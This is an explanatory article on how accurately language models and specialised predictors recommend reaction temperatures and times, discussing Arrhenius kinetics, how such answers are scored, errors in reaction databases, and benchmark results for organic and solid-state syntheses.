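# How reliable language models are when they recommend reaction temperatures and times in chemistry

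## What temperature and time do in a reaction, and how a model produces a number for them

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by continuing the text they receive. The best-known ones run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and chemists and students now ask them practical questions, including how hot to run a reaction and for how long. The answer is often a short phrase like "80 °C, 12 h", which some people use without checking. Judging it requires some knowledge of chemistry, because the two numbers depend on each other, and of how models work, because a model can produce the same phrase through quite different processes.

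### Conditions, yield and selectivity

Many students make aspirin in their first organic chemistry course. They mix salicylic acid with acetic anhydride, add a few drops of a strong acid as a catalyst, warm the flask in a water bath for about 15 minutes, then cool it and collect the crystals. Salicylic acid and acetic anhydride are the starting materials. The reaction conditions are everything else the student chooses: any further reagents, the catalyst, the solvent if there is one, the amounts, the temperature, the time and the atmosphere over the mixture. *Data-driven recommendation of agents, temperature, and equivalence ratios for organic synthesis* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines conditions in much the same way, but also includes pressure and the type of vessel. The time, also called the duration or reaction time, is how long the mixture stays at its conditions before someone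 stops the reaction.

Yield is the amount of product obtained as a percentage of the most that could form. Two grams of salicylic acid can form at most 2.6 grams of aspirin, so a student who collects 2.0 grams has a yield of about 77%. Some of the missing aspirin stayed on the filter paper or dissolved in the wash water, and some of the salicylic acid may never have reacted.

Some of the salicylic acid may also have turned into a gummy by-product, which forms when its molecules link to each other in chains instead of reacting with the anhydride. Selectivity is the extent to which a reaction gives the wanted product rather than the alternatives. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets the field's vocabulary, expresses it as a ratio between the rate constants of the competing reactions. Distinguishing selectivity from yield matters in practice because unreacted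 starting material can still react. If the student stops too early, more time may rescue the batch, but material that heat has turned into the wrong product is usually spoiled for good.

### Why the two numbers belong together

Molecules react when they collide in the right orientation and with enough energy to break old bonds and form new ones. Chemists call that minimum the activation energy, Ea. Heating a mixture raises the share of molecules that have it, and the Arrhenius equation puts a number on the effect:

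k = A exp(−Ea/RT)

Here k is the rate constant, which measures how fast the reaction goes. A is the frequency factor, which covers how often molecules collide and how they are oriented when they do. R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). The exponential term, as Chemistry LibreTexts' *Collision Theory, Activation Energy, and the Arrhenius Equation* explains, is the fraction of molecules with enough energy to get over the barrier. To compare two temperatures, one divides one version of the equation by the other, and A drops out:

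ln(k₂/k₁) = (Ea/R)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

For a reaction with an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol, the Arrhenius equation gives a natural logarithm of about 1.05 for the ratio of the rate constants at 35 °C and 25 °C. The reaction therefore runs about 2.9 times faster at 35 °C.

Getting from speed to a result in the flask takes one more formula. In a first-order reaction the rate is proportional to the amount of starting material left, and the fraction converted after time t is

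conversion = 1 − exp(−kt)

This is one of the integrated rate laws, which relate the amount of reactant to elapsed time. OpenStax's *Integrated Rate Laws* covers the first-order law and two others. Conversion measures only how much starting material was used up, whatever it turned into, so the yield can't be higher than the conversion.

Suppose a recipe reaches 95% conversion in 4 hours at 35 °C. Then kt is about 3.0 and k about 0.75 per hour. At 25 °C k falls to about 0.26 per hour, and the same 4 hours give only about 65%. The recipe's time was right and remains right, for 35 °C. Extending the same arithmetic to other temperatures shows how far the pair can drift:

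| Temperature | Conversion after 4 hours | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 5% | about 9 days |
| 25 °C | 65% | about 11 hours |
| 35 °C | 95% | 4 hours |
| 50 °C | over 99.9% | just under 1 hour |
| 80 °C | over 99.9% | about 4.5 minutes |

A time such as "4 hours" can only be right or wrong for a given temperature, so a chemist has to choose the two together. Rescaling a recipe's time to another temperature requires the activation energy, which recipes hardly ever include. Warming a reaction from 25 °C to 35 °C speeds it up by a factor of 1.7 if the activation energy is 40 kJ/mol, but by a factor of about 11 if it is 185 kJ/mol, the value Chemistry LibreTexts calculates for the breakdown of hydrogen iodide.

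Raising the temperature to shorten a reaction can make it less selective, which is the main reason hotter and shorter isn't always better. If the wanted reaction has an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol and a competing one has 100 kJ/mol, a by-product that makes up 5% of what forms at 25 °C makes up about 12% at 65 °C. This happens because heat speeds up the reaction with the higher barrier more. Real mixtures also depart from the formula in other ways: catalysts stop working, products decompose, and some reactions release enough heat to raise their own temperature, which can make them dangerous.

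### Why chemists keep using the same few values

Published reaction temperatures cluster around certain values. In *A novel procedure towards accurate estimation of room temperature* (2014), the chemistry software company NextMove Software extracted reaction temperatures from US patent applications filed since 2001. Multiples of 5 and especially of 10 stood out, along with 78 °C and −78 °C. In a large database of patent reactions, Sun and colleagues found peaks at −78 °C, 0 °C and room temperature, and a broad hump between 80 and 120 °C. More than half of their temperatures fell between 20 and 30 °C.

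Most of these values come from equipment. Dry ice, which is solid carbon dioxide, turns to gas at −78 °C, so a bath of dry ice in acetone holds that temperature for as long as the ice lasts. Ice in water holds 0 °C. Room temperature needs no apparatus, but its value is vague. NextMove Software half-jokingly estimated it at about 23 °C by throwing out the round numbers and looking at what remained. For heating, chemists often use reflux, which means boiling the solvent under a condenser that returns the vapour to the flask. The mixture then stays close to the solvent's boiling point, however high the hotplate is set. Ethanol boils at 78 °C, which accounts for the other favourite and differs from the dry ice temperature only in sign.

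A convenient temperature may still be a careful choice. Sun and colleagues point out that chemists sometimes choose 0 °C over room temperature because of a subtle preference about selectivity, even though the reaction would work at either. The temperature meant by "reflux" depends on the solvent, and is about 35 °C in diethyl ether and about 111 °C in toluene.

Reaction times are reported less precisely than temperatures. Vaucher, Schwaller and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions*, remark that "overnight" has little quantitative meaning and indicates only that a reaction ran unattended outside working hours. Using such a word in a calculation requires choosing a number for it. *Text-to-Battery Recipe* (2024), which extracted battery-making procedures from papers, entered "overnight" as 8 hours and both "few" and "several"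 as 5. But a chemist who leaves at 5 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m. has run the reaction for 16 hours. In the worked example at 25 °C, 8 hours gives 88% conversion and 16 hours gives more than 98%.

Trained readers fill such gaps without noticing. In its guidance on writing up syntheses, the University of York traces the clipped style to the days when printing was expensive. It notes that a chemist can tell from "heated to reflux for 1 h" which glassware to assemble and how to heat it safely. A beginner learns much less from the phrase. Software has had to adapt to this style too. In *OSPAR*, a collection of procedures marked up for computers, the annotators labelled "room temperature" and even "ice/water" as temperatures.

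### How a model arrives at "80 °C, 12 h"

*Mining chemical information from open patents*, a paper about extracting reactions automatically, describes the reporting of syntheses as "highly stylised". Language models have been trained on a great deal of this text, and its regularity makes it easy to imitate.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or parts of numbers, and punctuation marks. During training it learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, an objective that Tharwani, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation*, write as a sum of terms of the form

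−log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the input, such as the reaction in question, and yₜ is the token that really came next. Training adjusts the model to make this sum small, which means giving high probability to the tokens in the actual text.

A model answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next token. Suppose the answer so far reads "Stir the mixture at". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Room" might get 40%, "80" 20% and "0" 10% (invented figures). The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Once the answer includes "80 °C for", the model computes new probabilities, and "12" may be more likely than "2" or "overnight". Different models split numbers into tokens differently.

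The 12 depends on the 80 because the model chose it with the 80 already on the page. That dependence comes from which temperatures and times appear together in the training text, and the model doesn't have to solve the Arrhenius equation to produce either number. Many current models generate pages of working before they answer, and that working can include a proper rate calculation. But the calculation needs an activation energy, and unless the user supplies one or the model looks one up, the model predicts that value token by token too.

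The training objective also ignores how far a wrong temperature is from the recorded one. If the recorded temperature is 80 °C, a model that favours "90" receives the same penalty as one that favours "20", provided both gave "80" the same probability. Treating temperatures as separate categories can still be reasonable. Sun and colleagues do so in a program that predicts temperatures rather than text, because the real distribution is too irregular for ordinary curve-fitting. For example, hardly anyone runs a reaction at about −27 °C, halfway between a dry-ice bath and room temperature.

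The associations a model learns can reflect real chemistry. In *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a general language model further on patent procedures to make a system called QFANG. They prompted it twice for a procedure for the same amide coupling, which joins an acid to an amine. When told to keep the reagents cheap, QFANG gave the coupling agent EDCI and a time of 16 hours. When told to aim for the highest purity regardless of cost, it gave the more expensive HATU and a time of 2 hours. The time changed with the reagents, as it should, and a user who copied the 2 hours into the EDCI procedure would have a poor recipe. Elsewhere, QFANG's output includes an instruction to wait for "24.00 hours", where the two decimal places come from the format.

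### Where the number comes from

An answer that a model produces in this way, from training alone and without consulting a document, database or tool, is called unaided recall. The term is slightly inexact, because the training data may have included the exact reaction a hundred times or never. The model follows the same steps in both cases and can give its answer in the same confident wording.

In retrieval, software searches for documents or for precedents, meaning reported experiments on the same or a similar reaction with their conditions and outcomes, and gives them to the model as it answers. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-5, a general model from OpenAI. For each reaction, they compared numerical fingerprints of the molecules involved to find the one or three most similar reactions in their collection, then placed those reactions and their procedures in the prompt. Vaucher and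 colleagues describe human chemists working in much the same way, starting from procedures for similar reactions and revising after they see the results. The model still has to decide what to carry over, because two reactions can share nearly all their atoms and still need different temperatures if their reagents differ.

A third possibility is for the assistant to pass the question to a specialised predictor, a model trained only on reaction records to output conditions. The program that Sun and colleagues built, QUARC, is one. It first proposes the catalysts, reagents and solvents, then uses them together with the reaction to choose a temperature from bins 10 °C wide between −100 and 200 °C, and it proposes amounts as well. It doesn't output a time. Sun and colleagues note that programs of this kind typically stop at the chemicals and the temperature, so an assistant that calls one will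 usually have to find the duration by recall or retrieval. "80 °C, 12 h" may then be two answers from two sources. (QFANG falls between the categories, being a general model with heavy extra training on reaction records.)

These can all look alike on the screen, so the user can't tell which one produced the number unless the assistant shows its searches and tool calls.

### Verification

Verification means checking a suggested value against a source or measurement independent of the model before acting on it. A chemist can read the temperature in the original paper, or do a small trial run and follow the reaction's progress. Asking the same model whether it is sure doesn't count as verification, nor does having a citation without reading the source. Sun and colleagues offer QUARC's predictions as starting points for experiment or for an expert to modify, which leaves the checking to the chemist.

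A chemist who skips verification runs the reaction at whatever temperature and time the model gave. If the time is "overnight", nobody is there to notice a mistake. The University of Victoria requires chemists to post an *Overnight Reaction Sheet* on the fume hood beside each reaction they leave running, with a contact number and the hazards described in terms a non-chemist can follow. Most skipped checks have milder consequences, such as a poor yield. A student might run the reaction from the worked example at 25 °C because an assistant gave "room temperature, 4 h", stop it after four hours, purify the product and record a poor yield, perhaps blaming the reagents. Thin-layer chromatography, a quick test that separates the compounds in a sample into visible spots, would have shown that a third of the starting material had not yet reacted.

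## What counts as a correct temperature or time

Suppose a published recipe heats a mixture at 80 °C for 16 hours in 1,4-dioxane, a solvent that boils at 101 °C. A chemist who hasn't seen the recipe asks three assistants what temperature to use. One answers 70 °C, another 25 °C and the last 120 °C, and all three give the time as 16 hours. Which of them did best depends on what "correct" means, and there are at least five standards in use:

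- exact match: the answer is the reported value
- tolerance: the answer lies within a set distance of the reported value, such as 20 °C
- some product: the reaction gives a useful amount of product at that value
- best result: no other value would give a higher yield or better selectivity
- safety: a chemist can run the reaction at that value, with the equipment available, without undue danger

Tests of models mostly use exact match or a tolerance, because software can apply both to a database without anyone doing an experiment. Chemists who run the reactions care about the other three criteria.

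### Three answers to one recipe

The reported 80 °C is enough to judge an exact match or a tolerance. Judging yield takes some chemistry that recipes leave out. Assume, as in the earlier example, a first-order reaction with an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol and a competing side reaction at 100 kJ/mol. Assume also that the recipe reaches 95% conversion and that by-product makes up 5% of what forms, so the yield is about 90%. The three answers then compare like this:

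| | 70 °C | 25 °C | 120 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with 80 °C | no | no | no |
| Within 20 °C | yes | no, 55 °C off | no, 40 °C off |
| Conversion after 16 hours | 74% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| By-product, as a share of what forms | 4% | 1.5% | 10% |
| Yield | 71% | 2% | 90% |
| Relation to the boiling point | below | below | 19 °C above |

All three answers are wrong under exact match, so it can't rank them. By distance from 80 °C, the order is 70, 120, 25. By yield, it is 120, 70, 25, and the 120 °C answer gives as high a yield as the recipe if the product survives 16 hours at that temperature. The 120 °C answer is the least safe. Dioxane refluxes at about 101 °C, so reaching 120 °C requires a sealed vessel, and glassware not built for pressure can burst. The two cooler answers avoid that risk, though staying below the boiling point doesn't by itself make a reaction safe.

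Whether 25 °C counts as correct depends heavily on the assumed activation energy. If that energy were 40 kJ/mol instead of 80, the same 16 hours would give about 22% conversion, which is poor but enough for a chemist who only needs a small sample.

The recipe doesn't necessarily give the best result either. Under the original assumptions, 70 °C for 35 hours reaches the same 95% conversion with slightly less by-product, and so a slightly higher yield, but neither number matches the recipe. An answer of 70 °C for 16 hours matches the recipe's time and yields 71%. A test that marks temperature and time separately would therefore give the lower-yielding answer a higher score.

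Tolerances have a similar weakness, because they can accept an answer that works poorly. An answer of 60 °C is within 20 °C of the recipe's temperature, but the reaction would reach only 44% conversion after 16 hours. For times, a tolerance makes more sense as a ratio than as a number of hours. Stopping 4 hours early still gives 89% conversion in the 16-hour reaction, but only 45% in a reaction that needs 5 hours.

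### Why an exact-match score can understate a model

Chemists can often make the same compound at several temperatures and in several solvents, but the literature usually records only one combination. *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (Beker, Roszak and colleagues, 2022) collected 16,748 published examples of one type of reaction. Only 1,037 of them, about 6%, involved the same starting materials and product under different conditions. Beker and colleagues point out that a condition missing from the literature is untested and may work well.

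An exact-match score counts a prediction as a failure if it differs from the recorded value, even if nobody has tested it. Sun and colleagues, who built the specialised predictor QUARC, accept that such scores understate how often predictions would work in practice. In their example, a recipe uses 1.3 equivalents of a reactant (1.3 molecules for each molecule of the scarcest starting material) and the model predicts 1.4. The reaction may well succeed with either amount.

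*Crucible* (2026), a test of AI agents on chemistry tasks, includes a task to recommend a catalyst, a solvent and a temperature for attaching a Boc group, a removable protecting group, to the nitrogen of a lactam, which is a ring containing an amide. In its working, MiMo-V2.6-Flash described the typical conditions as dichloromethane or THF at room temperature or 0 °C, with the catalyst DMAP only sometimes. The reference record had THF and DMAP, and the model's answer counted as incorrect. Chemists often add DMAP for lactams, which react more slowly than ordinary amines, so the model may have made a real mistake. But the score doesn't depend on whether the reaction would have worked, and it doesn't reflect the temperature because the record had none.

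Some tests deliberately leave out temperature. *Text-Augmented Multimodal LLMs for Chemical Reaction Condition Recommendation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) scores its model on strict matches for catalyst, solvents and reagents, but not on temperature or time. A high score for "reaction conditions" may therefore be no evidence that a model can recommend the right temperature or time.

One remedy is to accept more than one answer. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained two models on a company's electronic lab notebooks to choose the chemicals for a reaction that joins nitrogen to an aromatic ring. The model that could learn several right answers for each reaction was more accurate than the one that learned only one. They also found that chemists' preferred chemicals changed over time, so a model trained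 on old records becomes less useful, and matching a record partly means matching the habits of its period.

Sun and colleagues suggest scoring a prediction against every reported set of conditions for the same reaction. They also suggest keeping condition-screening tables, which chemists often publish to show the conditions they tried for a reaction and the result of each. *RxnOptBench* (2026) builds its questions from such tables. In one table, an electrochemical reaction at room temperature gave a 59% yield at 10 milliamps and 92% at 20 milliamps. Comparisons like this make it possible to test whether predicted conditions give a better result, as well as whether they give any product, although a printed table rarely includes everything the chemists tried.

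### How close specialised predictors come

Specialised predictors are a benchmark for language models because researchers have tested them on very large sets of recorded reactions. *Using Machine Learning To Predict Suitable Conditions for Organic Reactions* (Gao, Struble and colleagues, 2018) describes an early and influential one, a neural network trained on about 10 million reactions from Reaxys, a commercial database. It predicted a temperature within 20 °C of the recorded one in 60 to 70% of test cases, and more often when it had also chosen the right chemicals. Its top ten suggestions included a close match to the recorded catalyst, solvent and reagent 69.6% of the time.

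Scores like these are hard to interpret alone because chemists reuse a few conditions so often that a simple rule can score well. Researchers usually compare them with a popularity baseline, which always predicts the most common condition for that class of reaction and needs only a table of counts.

Beker and colleagues compared models with a baseline that picks the most popular options for Suzuki couplings, in which a palladium catalyst joins two ring systems. The models predicted the base and solvent, not the temperature. The most common class of base was correct 76.8% of the time, and their best simple network was correct 80.6% of the time. For solvents, sorted into six classes, the correct class was among the three most popular 75.5% of the time and among the network's top three predictions 81.2% of the time. They concluded that the models did not do significantly better than popularity.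 That seems too strong for the first choice of solvent, where the network scored 51.7% and the baseline 29.8%, even though results varied by about 8 points between runs.

The criticism is better supported when the question is which conditions are best. Beker and colleagues found 316 pairs of experiments in which chemists had run the same coupling under two sets of conditions and got yields more than 10 points apart. The more popular set gave the higher yield in 43.7% of pairs. The model from Gao and colleagues picked the better set 35.4% of the time, and two later models did so 47.0% and 51.3% of the time, so none did appreciably better than chance. The yields predicted by Beker and colleagues' own networks barely changed with the conditions. The best network had an average error of 15.6 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for guessing 77% for every reaction.

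They explain that chemists look up what others did and repeat it, or use whatever solvent is on the shelf. The records therefore mostly reflect habit and provide little evidence about which alternative would have been better. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* describes the same limit: models that predict conditions directly ignore yield and target the conditions used most often, which are often not the best ones for a particular reaction.

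QUARC, a model that Sun and colleagues at MIT published in 2025, is a more recent point of comparison and deals with temperature directly. Its stated goal is to recommend conditions that give product "with non-negligible yield", which is the some-product standard, but its scores measure agreement with records. The data come from Pistachio, a commercial collection of about 15 million reactions extracted from patents, of which nearly 5 million are unique. Sun and colleagues divided the data by document, so no patent contributed to both training and testing. They built two versions of the model, one that represents molecules as graphs of connected atoms and another that uses lists of structural features.

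They compared both with two baselines. The popularity baseline used very narrow classes, so couplings of bromides and chlorides counted as different reactions. The nearest-neighbour baseline found the most similar recorded reaction in the same class and copied its conditions.

QUARC's temperature bins are 10 °C wide, and both versions had a mean absolute error of about 1.8 bins. That works out to 18 °C, though Sun and colleagues describe it as between 20 and 30 °C. If 80 °C belongs to the 80–90 °C bin, the three answers to the dioxane recipe would be off by one bin for 70 °C, six for 25 °C and four for 120 °C. Both versions beat both baselines. Sun and colleagues tested the temperature step separately from the choice of chemicals, so the 1.8 bins don't include the error that mistakes in choosing chemicals would add in ordinary use.

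The average also hides how many of the recorded reactions ran at room temperature. A program that always answered "25 °C" would be exactly right more than half the time but useless for the dioxane recipe. The version of QUARC that did best on temperature also predicts room temperature too often and has trouble telling reactions at room temperature from reactions in an ice bath. Anyone who quotes an average error for a language model should check whether its test reactions are equally tilted towards room temperature, since a low average may come mostly from easy cases.

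Sun and colleagues also ran a stricter test on 133,993 reactions, in which the chemicals, the temperature bin and the amounts all had to match the record. QUARC again scored highest, followed by the nearest-neighbour baseline and then the popularity baseline. In reply to Beker and colleagues, Sun and colleagues write that trained models give "modest improvements across all condition prediction tasks". For the choice of chemicals, QUARC's advantage was largest on reactions known to be sensitive to conditions, such as joining nitrogen to aromatic rings. The popularity baseline did well on reductions and on removing protecting groups, where a few standard methods nearly always work.

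The two findings are compatible because Beker and colleagues tested one family of reactions, while QUARC's modest advantage is an average over many. That advantage is in reproducing the conditions chemists reported. Sun and colleagues did not try to predict the highest-yielding conditions, which they think must be found by experiment because the data needed to predict them don't exist. QUARC also doesn't predict reaction times, so it provides no comparable benchmark for them.

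### Errors in the records

A prediction that matches a record counts as correct even if the record is wrong. Beker and colleagues examined 50 random entries from Reaxys and 50 from USPTO, a public collection of reactions that software extracted from US patents. About a tenth of the Reaxys entries and as many as half of the USPTO entries had problems. Roughly 20% of the Suzuki couplings they took from Reaxys had no recorded temperature.

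Sun and colleagues found that text extraction sometimes turns "100 °C" into "100 0C", which makes their software miss the reaction temperature and store the work-up temperature in the database instead. The work-up is the washing and separating that follows a reaction, and chemists typically do it at room temperature. When such a record appears in a test, a model that answers 25 °C is marked correct, and a model that answers 100 °C, the true value, is marked eight bins off. In training data, the same error trains a model to predict room temperature for a reaction that needs heat. Some of the peak at room temperature must therefore come from these errors.

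Catalysts disappear from reaction records in much the same way. Sun and colleagues describe "CuI" (copper iodide) being recorded as "CuL", after which the catalyst is dropped from the record. The recorded temperature may then be accurate for the reaction with copper but far too low for the reaction without it.

Few records list everything that took part in the reaction. *Completing and Balancing Database Excerpted Chemical Reactions* reports that only 3.3% of USPTO records and 7.2% of Reaxys records, as stored, had the same atoms on both sides. *Reaction rebalancing* treats such omissions as a particularly serious problem for machine learning. For temperature, the harm depends on what is missing. Leaving out water as a by-product does little harm, but leaving out a reactant can make two different reactions look the same.

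Databases also contain few failures. *Conditional Variational AutoEncoder to Predict Suitable Conditions for Hydrogenation Reactions* describes the data on conditions in large commercial databases as sparse and lacking negative examples. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* reports that yields for one widely used reaction skew high in both patents and journals. A database can contain hundreds of reactions that worked at 80 °C and nothing on whether 25 °C or 120 °C would have failed. To address the shortage of failures, Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhancing chemical synthesis*, generated plausible but presumably unsuitable conditions and trained their model to reject them. Some of those conditions may be suitable, since many untested conditions would work.

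### How often published procedures fail when repeated

A procedure can fail even if a database has copied it perfectly. The best figures come from Organic Syntheses, a journal that publishes a procedure only after a member of its editorial board has had it repeated in their own laboratory. *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (Bergman and Danheiser, 2016) reports that the journal rejected 7.5% of submissions between 2010 and 2016 because the checkers couldn't get close enough to the reported yield or selectivity. Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013) cites an earlier editorial by Danheiser that gave a rejection rate of about 12% for 1982 to 2005 and 3 to 5% more recently. *A Celebration of the Publication of the 100th Volume of Organic Syntheses* (Faul and Brummond, 2023) puts the rate at about 10% since 1982.

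Procedures in ordinary papers probably fail more often, because chemists who submit to this journal know that someone will check their work, and the checkers can ask them for help. The journal's *Instructions for Authors* also require considerably more detail than other journals usually print. Even so, a model that reproduced every submitted procedure word for word would have given its users a failing recipe about once in 13 tries. Faul and Brummond mention a 2016 survey in which 87% of chemists had tried and failed to reproduce another laboratory's experiment. That figure counts chemists who had failed at least once, so it isn't a failure rate for procedures.

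Sometimes the cause is a temperature detail that a typical record would omit. Faul and Brummond describe a procedure from Danheiser's laboratory for making 1,3-diynes, in which the mixture itself had to stay below −70 °C while the chemist added one reagent to a strong base. This kept a by-product to traces. A mixture that gives off heat can be warmer than the dry-ice bath around it. A database entry of "−78 °C" would be accurate for the bath but would omit the instruction that made the procedure work.

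In other cases, a low yield has little to do with temperature or time. Master Organic Chemistry's *Fun and Miscellaneous* (2015) describes how a chemist named Docherty repeated a published reaction with a reported yield of 85%. He got 15%, with much of the starting material left over. Another chemist who tried the reaction found that it didn't proceed at all without oxygen. An assistant could have recommended the paper's exact temperature and time, and its user could still have got a 15% yield.

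Checked procedures, such as those in Organic Syntheses, would make much better test questions than ordinary records. The journal prints the yields its checkers obtained. But there are few checked procedures. Faul and Brummond count about 7,000 reactions in the journal, compared with about 150 million in SciFinder, a commercial index of the chemical literature.

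## Recalling temperatures and times from published recipes

Published conditions should be the easiest for a model to give, because they may have been in its training text. The most direct tests of temperature come from solid-state chemistry, where researchers make ceramics and battery materials by heating mixed powders. Tests on organic reactions mostly score whole written procedures, in which the temperature and time are only a few words.

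### Calcination and sintering

Barium titanate is a ceramic used in capacitors. To make it, chemists grind barium carbonate together with titanium dioxide and heat the powder in a furnace, often in two stages. The first stage, calcination, drives off carbon dioxide and lets atoms diffuse between grains until barium titanate forms. The second, sintering, is usually hotter and fuses the grains into a dense solid.

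Solid-state inorganic synthesis has no solvent whose boiling point would limit the temperature, so the range of possible temperatures is much wider than in organic chemistry. Karpovich, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Inorganic Synthesis Reaction Condition Prediction with Generative Machine Learning*, give a range of 200 to 2,000 °C, compared with −100 to 300 °C for the organic reactions that Gao and colleagues used. They also note that sintering tends to be 100 to 300 °C hotter than calcination.

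An error of 100 °C would ruin most reactions in a flask. It is less serious in a furnace but still matters. If a process has an activation energy of 300 kJ/mol (an assumed value), lowering the temperature from 1,230 °C to 1,130 °C makes it about 5.5 times slower, so a 6-hour step would need about 33 hours.

### Seven models and 1,000 recipes

Prein, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*, tested how well general models recall calcination and sintering temperatures. They chose 1,000 recipes that reported both temperatures from a collection that Kononova and colleagues had extracted from journal articles with software. Each prompt gave the balanced equation for one reaction, along with 40 other recipes and their answers, and asked for the temperature and time of both steps. None of the 40 recipes came from the test set.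 The seven models all came out in the first half of 2025 and had no extra training for the task. The test is close to unaided recall, although the 40 examples also give a model a fair idea of typical values.

The mean absolute errors, in degrees Celsius, were as follows:

| | Sintering | Calcination |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering with the average temperature | 192 | 177 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 132 | 143 |
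| Grok 3 Mini | 131 | 152 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 114 | 137 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 106 | 132 |
| GPT-4.1 | 105 | 126 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 103 | 136 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 101 | 127 |
| Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek averaged | 96 | 126 |
| Gemini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek averaged | 97 | 123 |

The top row is a baseline that uses no knowledge of the reaction and predicts 1,230 °C for every sintering step and 979 °C for every calcination. Gemini 2.0 Flash reduced the baseline's sintering error by nearly half, but GPT-4.1, the best single model for calcination, reduced the calcination error by less than a third. Much of the models' apparent knowledge of calcination temperatures is therefore knowledge of the typical range. Some errors were also much larger than the average. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 142 °C for Gemini on sintering and 174 °C for GPT-4.1 on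 calcination.

Prein and colleagues offer two reasons why calcination is harder. Reported calcination temperatures vary more relative to their average, and they may depend more on details missing from the records, such as grain size. They cite an experiment by Pavlović and colleagues in which an extra hour of milling lowered the calcination temperature of barium titanate by over 100 °C. A model given only the equation isn't told the milling time, which can change the temperature by almost as much as the model's average error. The prompt also asked for "optimal" conditions, while the score measured the distance from the reported ones.

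Averaging the answers of three models reduced the error by only about 4% for sintering and 2% for calcination, compared with the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced them by roughly 40%, so the models mostly missed the same recipes in the same direction. Some of this shared error must come from the records, since no model could predict one laboratory's unusual choice.

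Ordinary users rarely supply 40 worked examples. *CondMSP* (Noh, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of examples on a related task, in which GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, listed the operations in a recipe (mixing, heating, sintering and so on) in order. The model's first answer never matched the published sequence when it had no examples, but matched 11% of the time when it had 100. Much of that gain probably came from learning how to use the seven labels the test allowed. Examples may help less with temperatures, which need no special vocabulary.

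### Rules of thumb and specialised predictors

Long before language models, chemists could estimate furnace temperatures with Tammann's rule, which puts the start of a reaction between solids at two-thirds of the melting point, in kelvin, of whichever ingredient melts first. For example, one recipe in the prompt that Prein and colleagues used calls for heating lithium carbonate with titanium dioxide to make lithium titanate. Lithium carbonate melts first, at about 723 °C (996 K), so the rule puts the start of the reaction at 664 K (391 °C). In the recipe, the mixture is calcined at 600 °C and sintered at 1,100 °C.

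Karpovich and colleagues applied the rule to their own collection of recipes and report a mean absolute error of 679 °C and a root-mean-square error of 597 °C for calcination. At least one of these figures is wrong, because the root-mean-square error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error. Still, an error near 600 °C is more than three times as large as that of always guessing the average. For sintering, they added 200 °C to the rule's result, and the error was 529 °C.

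Much of this failure comes from using Tammann's rule for the wrong purpose. The rule estimates the temperature at which a reaction starts, but chemists usually heat the powder well beyond that so that the reaction finishes in a reasonable time. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) tested the rule's estimates of starting temperatures by heating 1,035 pairs of common ingredients in an automated laboratory, each at the temperature the rule gives. Of the 1,000 pairs whose products they could analyse, only 25% had formed a compound from both ingredients. On 26 reactions with measured starting temperatures, the rule was off by 131 °C on average. A language model that applied the rule, which is common in the literature, would therefore often give too low a temperature even for the start of a reaction.

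In 2021, Karpovich and colleagues built a generative model that did far better than the rule. The model is a neural network that takes the formulas of the ingredients and the product and generates a range of plausible temperatures and times. The averages of its ranges were off by 132 °C for calcination and 130 °C for sintering. In a harder version of the test, no combination of elements in the test set appeared in the training data, and both errors rose to about 147 °C. Without any special training, the best general models of 2025 did slightly better than the 2021 model, though on a different selection of recipes.

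Karpovich and colleagues also found that their prediction error depended heavily on the number of published reports for each material. For materials with at least five reports, predictions differed from the average reported temperature by only 57 °C for sintering and 75 °C for calcination. These materials may be easier to predict because chemists have studied them more, but the result fits the earlier point that comparing an answer with a single record can understate a model's accuracy.

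Newer specialised predictors have lower reported errors. Prein and colleagues generated 28,548 recipes with GPT-4.1 and trained a program called SyntMTE first on these, then on published recipes. Its mean absolute errors were 73 °C for sintering and 98 °C for calcination. Without the generated recipes they were 75 °C and 103 °C, so most of the accuracy came from the published data. For sintering, SyntMTE's root-mean-square error was 131 °C, only slightly below the 134 °C of the averaged language models, which suggests that it still made large errors on some recipes.

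When Noh and colleagues retested SyntMTE on materials absent from the training data, its error was 172 °C. They scored predictions of the highest temperature in each recipe and had to adapt SyntMTE to their data, so this result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. Their own system, CondMSP, which combines a fine-tuned language model with conventional statistical predictors, had an error of 132 °C on the same test. The large gap between SyntMTE's two results shows how much these errors depend on the choice of test recipes.

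### Had the models seen the answers?

All 1,000 test recipes came from published articles, so any of them may have been in the models' training text. Prein and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the models as recalling conditions. The possible overlap doesn't matter to a user who only wants a published temperature, but it is a serious problem for anyone who takes 101 °C as the likely error for a new material.

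The size of the errors suggests that the models did not simply repeat memorised recipes, which would have given the exact temperatures. They may instead have learned typical temperatures for families of compounds. The share of exactly correct answers would help to tell which explanation is right, but Prein and colleagues report only average measures of error.

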